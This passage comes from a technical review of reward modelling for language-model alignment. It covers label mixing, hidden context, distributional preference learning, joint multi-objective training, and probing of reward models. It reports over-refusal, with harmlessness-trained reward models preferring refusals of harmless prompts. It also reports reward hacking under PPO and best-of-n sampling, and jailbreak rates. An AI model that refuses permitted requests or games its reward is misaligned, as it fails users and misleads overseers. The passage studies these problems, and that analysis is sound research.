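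Even in this ideal case, adding the scores together loses information. Suppose a polite answer that leaks a phone number gets 2 for helpfulness, −3 for privacy and 0 for politeness, while an abusive answer that leaks nothing gets 2, 0 and −3. Both total −1, so the reward favors neither answer, and a developer who sees only the total can't tell which fault caused it. More comparisons would not recover the separate scores. If the first answer got 1 for helpfulness and −2 for privacy instead, its total and every preference probability would stay the same.

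The separate dimensions may survive in the hidden state, which the scalar reward compresses "into a point estimate" (*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, 2026). *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) tries to recover them by splitting preferences into perpendicular directions. The method yields 2,048 or 4,096 directions, depending on the model, but doesn't label them, so someone still has to check whether any of them measures privacy.

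### When each label reflects only one quality

Labels often come from different instructions, as in HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmfulness. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the reward model has to compare a refusal with an answer that complies. Labellers who judge helpfulness prefer the refusal 10 per cent of the time, and labellers who judge harmlessness prefer it 95 per cent of the time. The model doesn't know which kind of labeller produced a given label. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels concerns harmlessness, the refusal wins with probability

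$$p = 0.10\,(1-\alpha) + 0.95\,\alpha$$

and the loss is lowest when the refusal's score minus the other answer's score is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Share of harmlessness labels | Comparisons the refusal wins | Score gap in favour of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 |
| 47% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 78% | 1.27 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

With an equal mix of labels, the refusal scores only slightly higher than compliance, and with 20 per cent harmlessness labels, compliance scores clearly higher. The labellers' judgements are the same in both rows, so the share of labels has acted as a weight on harmlessness that nobody chose. Policy training then magnifies the difference. If the starting model refuses half the time and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 73 per cent of the time with the equal mix and about once in 21,000 answers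 with the 20 per cent mix.

This hidden weight limits how much a severe harm can count, because a labeller can't prefer the refusal more than 100 per cent of the time. With 20 per cent harmlessness labels, the refusal wins at most 28 per cent of comparisons, however harmful the alternative is. In a weighted sum, a severe enough harm can outweigh any amount of helpfulness.

Shares like these occur in practice. Harmlessness comparisons made up 49 per cent of the base set in HH-RLHF, but only 27 per cent once the later rounds are included. With the probabilities above, that drop would lower the refusal's win rate from 51.5 to 33 per cent. This didn't happen in the actual reward models because the prompts indicated which objective applied. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) found that models trained on both parts of HH-RLHF identified the type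 of prompt and applied the matching standard, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. The hidden weight therefore matters most when the model can't identify the type of prompt.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. The labeller's instructions are one example. Others are the labeller's identity, facts that only the labeller could see, and random lapses of judgement. Their main theorem describes how a single score combines labels from different contexts. Suppose the dataset compares all answers equally often and the network can give any answer any score. At the lowest loss, leaving out a small regularisation term, every answer $a$ satisfies

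$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all the other answers, and the right side is the average number of wins $a$ actually gets. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

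The answer with the highest average win rate may not have the highest average value, and it may lose head-to-head to another answer. In an example from the paper, 60 per cent of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value answer B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values answer C at 2. A has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time, which gives B the highest average win rate, 65 per cent. The Borda count depends on how often an answer wins and hardly at all on the margin, so an answer that most people slightly prefer can score well even if it greatly harms a few.

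Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This condition is unlikely to hold for safety, because labellers' instructions matter far more for an answer about explosives than for one about gardening. In general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. If half of labellers value answer B 3 points above answer A and the other half value it 1 point below, B's average value is 1 point higher. If the gaps are instead 1 point above and 3 points below, A's average value is 1 point higher. The labels split evenly in both cases, so they can't show which answer has the higher average. Numerical ratings can, because least-squares regression on them converges to the average.

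The ranking can also depend on which answers the developers sample. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider two equally large groups of users who disagree about two answers. When the share of a third answer in the data rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the top-ranked answer changes, even though the users' preferences stay the same and the data is unlimited. A developer who adds more refusals, or more half-compliant answers, to a preference dataset could alter the order of the other answers in the same way.

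*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the ratio between the highest average utility any policy could reach and the average utility RLHF delivers by fitting one "mythical" user to everyone's labels. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply users distinguish between answers when there is no KL limit, and it can grow exponentially when there is one. Whether or not there is a KL limit, a method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons keeps the ratio to about half of the lower bound for RLHF without a KL limit. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

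Agreement among labellers about safety would prevent the worst of this. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things but all subtract the same penalty for unsafe behaviour. If the penalty is larger than any possible difference in personal preference, everyone prefers every safe option to every unsafe one, and the learned score also ranks safe options above unsafe ones. In simulated robot tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the score still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe, but it overrated whatever the large group liked. Lin and Brown prove that once a group's share of the data passes a threshold, the score ranks options exactly as that group does.

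Datasets with separate helpfulness labels, such as BeaverTails, break the assumption on purpose, because those labels contain no safety penalty at all.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair is

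$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ and $r$ stand for the chosen and the rejected answer. A larger $s$ moves the prediction towards 50 per cent, so answers that win and lose unpredictably should get wide distributions. Another version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF by the other standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed whether a label was about helpfulness or harmlessness. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and gave them pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scores higher.

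| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

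The cautious rows rank answers by the 0.01 quantile of the distribution, the score that an answer has a 1 per cent chance of falling below. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −1.33 and the safe answer's is −0.20, so the safe answer ranks higher. Ranking by a low quantile resembles scalarisation by the lowest score, except that the model has to infer the separate scores from disagreement in the labels.

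DPL also detected that its input was missing information. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in scores for mixed labels, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels. Still, the best cautious model preferred the harmful answer more than three times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so this test does not show whether a policy would find harmful answers with deceptively narrow distributions.

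Disagreement between real annotators is a harder test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found conflicting preferences in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another, both with several labels per pair. In single-score models, a small gap between the two answers' scores identified the divisive pairs slightly worse than chance. The mean-and-deviation version of DPL identified them a little better than chance, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it predicted the preferred answer only 53 and 57 per cent of the time. A modified version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators prefer an answer, scored 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted preferences as accurately as a single-score model.

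In their analysis of causes, differences in length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of the conflicts in the two datasets, and the choice between refusing and complying in 5 and 4 per cent. This suggests a further problem for safety, because a cautious reward trained on such data would mostly penalise answers for styles that people disagree about.

### What extra labels can reveal

An even split between two answers can mean that labellers are firmly divided into two groups, that each of them is choosing at random, or that all of them consider the answers equal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either-or labels for a pair cannot distinguish these cases. DPL therefore has to rely on comparisons with other answers and on assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

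Asking the same person twice helps distinguish disagreement between groups from noise. In the refusal example with equal shares, two different labellers disagree 50 per cent of the time, but a labeller who keeps to one objective and judges the same pair again contradicts themselves only 14 per cent of the time. The narrow 52.5 per cent majority therefore combines two groups with opposite and fairly stable views. Letting labellers abstain reveals the ties. Shirali and colleagues also find that a second label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

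Some extensions give up the single score. *MiCRo* (2025) models preferences as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, with proportions that depend on the prompt, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices. Both are better suited to matters of taste than to safety, since someone who wants working malware will prefer the answer that supplies it. Shirali and colleagues similarly argue that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a shared standard of safety matters more than individual preferences.

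When the hidden context is the labeller's instructions, developers have an easier remedy. They wrote those instructions, so they can store them with each label. They can then train separate outputs, or at least set the balance between the objectives deliberately.

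## Does training on separate scores improve the single score?

Developers who have labels for separate objectives can train one network to output both the separate scores and a single score, then use only the single score as the reward. Training the separate scores changes the hidden state that all outputs share, so the single score might depend on qualities that training on preference pairs alone would not have captured.

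*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests this with a method called SMORM. It puts two linear layers on one language model. The first gives a single score $r_s = w_S \cdot h$, and the second gives a vector of attribute scores, $W_M h$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot (h_c - h_r)\big)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_M h - s \big\|^2$$

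where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected answers and $s$ is the vector of ratings. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs, and the second is the regression loss on rated answers. Both terms change the network's weights, whereas the ArmoRM team fitted its 19 outputs to a frozen network. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets.

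### Tests for reward hacking

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, and on HelpSteer2's ratings for its five attributes. They kept only the HelpSteer2 answers that also appear in Skywork, so the ratings added labels but no new text.

They then optimised against the reward in two ways, using prompts from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback. The first was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n up to 405. A larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback provided a "gold" score, which stood in for human judgement.

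Gold scores rose steadily under SMORM in both PPO and best-of-n sampling and ended above those of every alternative. The single score alone did about as well as the average of the single and attribute scores. The gold score fell during PPO with ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length, and in best-of-n sampling with GRM, another earlier method, which adds a text-generation loss to reward training.

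The researchers also trained a single-score model and an attribute model separately and averaged their outputs. In best-of-n sampling, this combination did worse than the single-score model alone because the attribute model was too inaccurate. Averaging in scores from a separately trained attribute model can therefore make a reward worse.

With Mistral 7B, a larger model, the ordinary single score showed no clear reward hacking on the new prompts, but SMORM still achieved higher gold scores. GPT-4o also compared answers from policies trained with PPO. It chose SMORM's policy over the ordinary one 76 per cent of the time when the reward models were trained on 40,000 preference pairs, and 71 per cent of the time with 400,000.

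The attribute scores suggest that training on the ordinary reward made the policy's responses more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. Training on SMORM's single score raised all five attributes. But these scores came from SMORM's own attribute outputs, which favours a policy trained with rewards from the same network.

None of the five attributes is about harm. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer2 excludes unsafe content and personal information, so the network could not have learned to recognize a leaked address from its ratings.

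### Effects on safety accuracy

SMORM nevertheless improved the single score's accuracy on RewardBench's safety items in some settings:

| Network | Preference pairs | Ratings | Single score alone | SMORM's single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 66.2% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 73.8% | 78.8% |
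| Mistral 7B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork, 80,000 | HelpSteer2 | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 45.2% | 44.3% |

Training on separate scores improves the single score by about 15 points with 40,000 pairs, but the gains shrink or disappear with more data. The single-score results in the first four rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. In the two Llama rows, where the researchers trained both models themselves, the difference is less than one point either way.

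HelpSteer2 has no labels about harm, so such labels can't explain the large gains. The ratings may weaken a preference for long, elaborate answers, which would help short refusals score higher. Averaging in the attribute scores can, however, reduce accuracy. In the fifth row, it would lower safety accuracy to 74.5 per cent, below that of the single score trained alone.

Joint training also improved the attribute scores. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 preference pairs, the mean attribute score ranked 83.6 per cent of the safety items correctly, compared with 54.3 per cent for a model trained on the ratings alone. The gain presumably came from the preference pairs, so in this case training the single score improved the separate ones.

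It is also unclear whether the ratings need to cover several attributes. The standard Bradley–Terry model's safety accuracy rose from 90.5 per cent with preference pairs alone to 93.7 per cent when Wang and colleagues first trained it on ratings of a single attribute, helpfulness. SMORM's experiments always used several attributes, so they don't separate the benefit of having ratings from the benefit of rating several attributes.

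### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

The researchers offer a theorem, the "implicit multi-attribute effect", to explain why the single score does so well by itself. It states that for every prompt and answer,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

If $c$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ is small, an answer with a high single score must also have a high average attribute score.

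In the proof, the constant $c$ is the average gap in mean attribute score between chosen and rejected answers, divided by the average gap in single score. If chosen answers lead by 0.3 on the attributes and by 1.5 on the single score, $c$ is 0.2. The theorem assumes that chosen answers have, on average, a mean attribute score at least as high as that of rejected answers. This is plausible for correctness or coherence, but less so for safety if the labels reward helpfulness alone, because full instructions for making methamphetamine would then be chosen over a refusal. The assumption could still hold in that case, since gains on other attributes can outweigh a negative gap on safety.

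The theorem also bounds only the mean. If attribute scores run from 0 to 1 and the theorem guarantees a mean of 0.8, an answer could still score 1 on four of five attributes and 0 on the fifth. With 19 harm types, a guaranteed mean of 0.94 would still allow a complete failure on one of them.

Whether the bound rules out anything depends on $\varepsilon$, which the paper never estimates. For the mean attribute score, the proof's argument gives

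$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\; u$$

Here $B$ is the maximum length of a hidden state, and $u$ is the typical size of the part of the attribute gap that the single score doesn't predict. The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is the mean squared difference between the two hidden states of a pair, measured along the direction in which they differ least.

This formula sets a minimum for $\varepsilon$. Two hidden states of length $B$ or less are at most $2B$ apart, so their mean squared distance is at most $4B^2$. That total is spread over $d$ perpendicular directions, so the smallest share is at most $4B^2/d$. The factor in front of $u$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, which is 32 for Mistral 7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 components.

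Suppose two answers typically differ by half a point in mean attribute score, on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, and this gap correlates at 0.9 with the gap in single score. Then $u$ is $0.5 \times \sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 0.22, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 7. Even if $c\,r_s$ is 4, the top of the scale, the theorem guarantees only a mean above −3, which is already certain because no rating is below 0. The real $\varepsilon$ is probably much larger, because hidden states vary little in many directions. According to the paper, they have more dimensions than the data require.

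The theorem also does not explain why joint training helps. Its proof treats the network as fixed and replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, which can lead to a different weight vector. Any two linear outputs fitted this way to a frozen network would satisfy the same kind of inequality. The value of $c$ depends on how the hidden states relate to the ratings. That relationship exists even if no output is fitted to it, so leaving the attribute outputs untrained would not by itself reduce $c$ to zero, contrary to the researchers' argument.

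A second theorem states that joint training lowers the squared error of both outputs. The theorem uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the training data determine the network's weights. Training the same network on a second task adds information, so the estimates of the weights become more precise. The theorem assumes that one set of weights is right for both tasks and that training finds it. When the researchers weighted the attribute loss ten times as heavily as the Bradley–Terry loss, SMORM's single score did slightly worse on RewardBench than the ordinary single score.

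### Training helpfulness and harmlessness in parallel

*Pragma-VL*, which trains a model that reads both images and text, is a closer test for safety because one of its separate scores is harmlessness. GPT-4o rated each answer from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness and chose weights to suit the request. It put all the weight on helpfulness for a harmless question and all of it on harmlessness for a request for something clearly dangerous. The weighted sum of the two ratings is the target for the overall score, which serves as the reward.

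The parallel design trains outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score together. The researchers compared it with the single-output and sequential designs on the same data, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ranking accuracy in the table covers pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Successful attacks | Safe answers, combined risks |
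|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Single | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 58.5% | 65.1% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| Parallel, full method | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

The last column shows results on SIUO, a test set that pairs images and texts that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. The full method adds two training stages before reinforcement learning to teach the model to recognise risks in images. The row above the full method leaves out those stages, so it shows more clearly what the reward model contributes.

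The comparison between the single and parallel designs is strong evidence for joint training. The parallel model was trained on the same answers with separate ratings added, and its overall score became much more accurate. Its policy also gave better answers, but it did not resist attacks better than the single-score policy, whose stock refusals blocked many attacks but made it much less helpful. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts, so part of the improvement may reflect its particular standards, such as giving an unexplained refusal a harmlessness rating of only 0.

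The sequential design had a disadvantage unrelated to the order of training. Its last layer received only the two scores, not the request, so it could not adjust the weights of helpfulness and harmlessness to suit the request.

*Pragma-VL* also builds on SMORM's results to present a theorem that the parallel design has the lowest error of the three. The proof orders the designs by upper limits on their ranking errors, but a design with a lower limit can still have a higher error. For example, limits of 0.10 and 0.20 are compatible with errors of 0.09 and 0.05. The proof also assumes that the second stage of the sequential design retrains the network and spoils what the first stage learned, but in the experiment the researchers froze the network during that stage. The case for the parallel design therefore depends on the experiments.

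### Harm types as separate scores

*Pragma-VL*'s training data covers 20 harm categories, including privacy invasion, animal abuse and terrorism, but combines them into a single harmlessness rating. The trained policy's harmlessness scores rose in nearly every category of the paper's main test set. Most of the safety data came from the same source as that test set, so the result is weak evidence about harms with little training data.

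The closest test with separate harm types is ENCORE, where equal weighting of the ten safety outputs beat a single score when both started from the Skywork reward model. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from FsfairX, and the single score did better on RewardBench's safety items, with 79.3 per cent against 77.7. The ten outputs did far better on questions that a model should decline (84.5 per cent against 46.3) but far worse on harmless prompts with alarming words (42 per cent against 78). All ten rules concern safety and none rewards a useful answer, which may explain the bias towards refusal. ENCORE replaces the single score instead of training one alongside the ten outputs, so it doesn't test whether the harm-type labels would improve a single score.

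Other studies favour separate objectives, but they changed more than the labels. Ji and colleagues found that policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels did better on both than policies trained on its combined labels. However, they used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the combined ones, so the training method differed too. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation tool's scores for harms such as harassment and violence on harmful prompts, and a general reward model on harmless ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusal than using one preference reward for all prompts, but the two rewards are separate functions that share no training.

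Training on several objectives at once can also worsen performance on one of them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports policy experiments in which one model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. This made them more faithful to their sources, but they lost most of the content they should have covered.

Joint training has improved a single score for general answer quality and, in *Pragma-VL*, for overall helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these experiments shows that it makes the score more sensitive to a particular harm. To test this for privacy, developers could train the same reward model with and without a privacy output and compare how sensitive each version's single score is to a privacy breach.

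## What do studies find inside trained reward models?

Researchers study what information a reward model represents internally by training probes on its hidden states, switching off individual units, or splitting the hidden states into simpler features. These studies show a good deal about harmlessness as a whole but very little about separate harm types.

### Probing for six qualities

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a probe can predict six qualities from a reward model's hidden state. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF's severity grades, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer's ratings. The easy version has two classes for each quality, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version has three, which for harm are none, minor,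 and moderate or severe.

MRMBench freezes the reward model and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the top layer's hidden state at the last token. For each quality, the classifier trains for one pass over roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and is tested on about 1,000 others. This measures whether the quality can be decoded from the hidden state, not whether the model's reward changes with it.

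An extended version of the paper, *Probing Preference Representations* by Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), has results for more models. The table gives accuracy on the easy version, and its first four rows use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Harmless | Complex | Verbose | Helpful | Coherent | Correct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 75.2 |
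| GPM | 90.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Skywork | 89.0 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| URM | 87.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 74.4 |

The Llama model in the first row had no reward training, according to the extended version's tables, although the paper's text at one point calls the baselines trained reward models. It averages 75.2 per cent, close to the 79.6 per cent for GPM, a reward model built on it. If the tables are right, most of the information was already in the model before reward training.

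The last row casts doubt on those means. Two other reward models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, have almost the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, although the larger model's scores seem to be in the wrong columns. Three unrelated networks are unlikely to match on six tasks unless their probes make the same predictions, and the simplest explanation is that the probes always predict the most common label. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the label shares in its test sets. It is consistent with the training labels, where one class accounts for 87 per cent of the complexity labels and 75 per cent of the verbosity labels, compared with 53 per cent for harmlessness. It would also explain why eleven reward models score exactly 90.9 on complexity.

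If the inference is right, RM-Gemma-2B's scores are the baseline a probe can reach without any information from the hidden state. Llama beats this baseline only on harmlessness, and GPM is clearly above it only on harmlessness. URM exceeds it by about three points on helpfulness and one on correctness. The means are therefore weak evidence about qualities other than harmlessness.

The harmlessness results are much more informative. The probe scores 26 points above the 54.5 per cent floor on Llama and 36 points above it on GPM, so about 70 per cent of the gain on GPM was already available before reward training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been trained to decline harmful requests, which may explain part of its gain, but Gemma 2 27B, a language model without such training, still reaches 70.2 per cent. Reward training therefore seems to sharpen a distinction already present in language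 models.

ArmoRM computes its 19 outputs from the frozen hidden states of FsfairX, a single-score reward model. Both models score 83.2 per cent on harmlessness in the easy version, and their scores are identical on all six tasks in the hard version. Adding named outputs to a frozen network makes its information easier to use but does not add new information.

On the hard version, GPM's harmlessness score falls only from 90.9 to 87.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that many reward models already capture subtle degrees of harm. But minor harm accounts for only about 8 per cent of the training examples, so if its share of the test set is similar, a probe would lose little accuracy by never predicting minor harm.

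Huo and colleagues also asked whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in training. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, using two sizes of Llama, and trained a policy with each. For every quality, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. For overall preference, they report a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench accuracy. However, the ten reward models differ mainly in size and amount of data, and more data could improve both the probe and the policy without one causing the other.

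Another experiment uses the hidden states to filter answers during policy training. For each quality, the researchers cluster labelled answers by hidden state and find each cluster's centre. They then leave out any new answer whose hidden state is too far from every centre, because they expect its reward to be less reliable. With this filter, the policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 57.4 to 62.5 per cent, while discarding the same number of answers at random gave 54.3 per cent.

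The researchers take closeness to a harmlessness centre as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. But the distance doesn't involve the output layer's weights, so it measures only resemblance to the labelled examples. Filtering by distance could also be risky for rare harms. If answers about an unfamiliar harm lie far from all the centres, the policy gets neither reward nor penalty for them.

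### Training on one objective or both

A network can encode harmlessness and still give it too little weight in the score. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied how one score serves two objectives by training single-score reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and three of SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

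The table shows how often the better of two answers scored higher, averaged over all six networks. Guessing would give 50 per cent. XSTest is a test set of unsafe prompts and of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Test | Better answer | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refuses | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
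| XSTest, harmless prompts | Complies | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Offensive requests | Refuses | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests | Refuses | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Do Not Answer | Refuses | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% |

The models trained on harmlessness alone prefer a refusal almost regardless of the request, and those trained on helpfulness alone prefer compliance. Only the models trained on both distinguish usefully between harmful and harmless requests, and they do so much better for some harms than for others. They prefer a refusal 87.0 per cent of the time when the request is offensive, but only 41.6 per cent of the time when it is dangerous.

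Training on the harmlessness half of the data alone produced 95.8 per cent on dangerous requests, so a lack of relevant harmlessness data can't explain that gap. Adding helpfulness labels largely undid the effect of the harmlessness labels. One plausible reason is that a dangerous request often looks like an ordinary request for instructions, while an offensive one contains words that identify it as offensive. The mixed model would then apply the helpfulness standard to many dangerous requests. Consistent with this explanation, the helpfulness-only models almost never prefer refusing a dangerous request, but do prefer refusing nearly a fifth of the offensive ones.

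Larger SmolLM2 models handle the mixture better:

| Mixed model | Refusal preferred, offensive | Refusal preferred, dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 72.0% | 15.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 90.3% | 35.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 86.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 94.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 84.0% | 44.3% |

On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, mixing lowered the smallest SmolLM2's accuracy by about six percentage points compared with the average of the two specialised models, but lowered the largest's by only one. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models combined the two objectives more easily. The average of 41.6 per cent therefore probably overstates the problem for reward models with eight billion parameters or more. But even the largest SmolLM2 has a gap of 26 points between offensive and dangerous requests, and GPT-2 does not improve steadily with size.

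Tanwar and Atanasova also measure retention, which is the mixed model's accuracy on pairs that at least one specialised model ranks correctly. It averages 0.62 on the harmlessness tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests, which they interpret as a substantial loss of learned behaviour. This overstates the loss, because the specialised models have opposite biases, towards refusing everything and towards refusing nothing, and no single score could keep both. On most safety pairs one of the specialised models is right whatever the request, so retention comes close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy, which is 61 per cent on the harmlessness tests.

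The specialised models also score ordinary answers in opposite ways. On AlpacaEval's easy comparisons, which pair a strong model's answers with a weak one's, the harmlessness-only models choose correctly 18 per cent of the time and the helpfulness-only models 87 per cent. On LLMBar's adversarial comparisons, where the worse answer looks appealing but misses the instruction, the harmlessness-only models score 64 to 74 per cent and the helpfulness-only models 21 to 41 per cent. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to greater robustness from harmlessness training. A simpler explanation is that harmlessness training lowers the scores models give to full, eager answers, which improves accuracy when those answers miss the instruction but reduces it when they are good.

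### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the individual units in each layer, to see how one network represents both objectives. For each objective, they averaged each neuron's activation over the relevant data and selected the 10 per cent with the highest averages. Most of the selected neurons are in the later layers.

The lists for the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlap by about 50 per cent, measured as the neurons on both lists divided by the neurons on either. At that rate, two lists of 100 neurons would have about 67 in common. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlap by 30 per cent, or about 46 neurons in 100, so the two objectives share more neurons than chance would produce. But both models start from the same pretrained network, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text. Such neurons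 would appear on both lists even if they were unrelated to either objective, and the random comparison doesn't rule this out.

The researchers then ablated the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on unsafe XSTest prompts from 98.7 to 71.2 per cent and raised it on harmless ones from 5.8 to 32.8. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, both figures moved about 27 points towards 50 per cent, as they would if ablation simply made the model's preferences more random. The scores also moved closer to zero. In the largest SmolLM2, ablation left accuracy on HH-RLHF between 48 and 52 per cent for all three kinds of training, no better than guessing. The selected neurons clearly affect the models' preferences, but this test can't distinguish suppression of the other objective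 from general damage.

In the mixed models, ablating the neurons shared by the harmlessness and helpfulness lists lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests. Ablating those found only on the harmlessness list lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 0.8 points respectively, and ablating those found only on the helpfulness list lowered it by 0.0 and 0.8. Because the lists overlap by 50 per cent, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others. That difference in size is too small to explain why ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy on the harmlessness tests by at least eight times as much.

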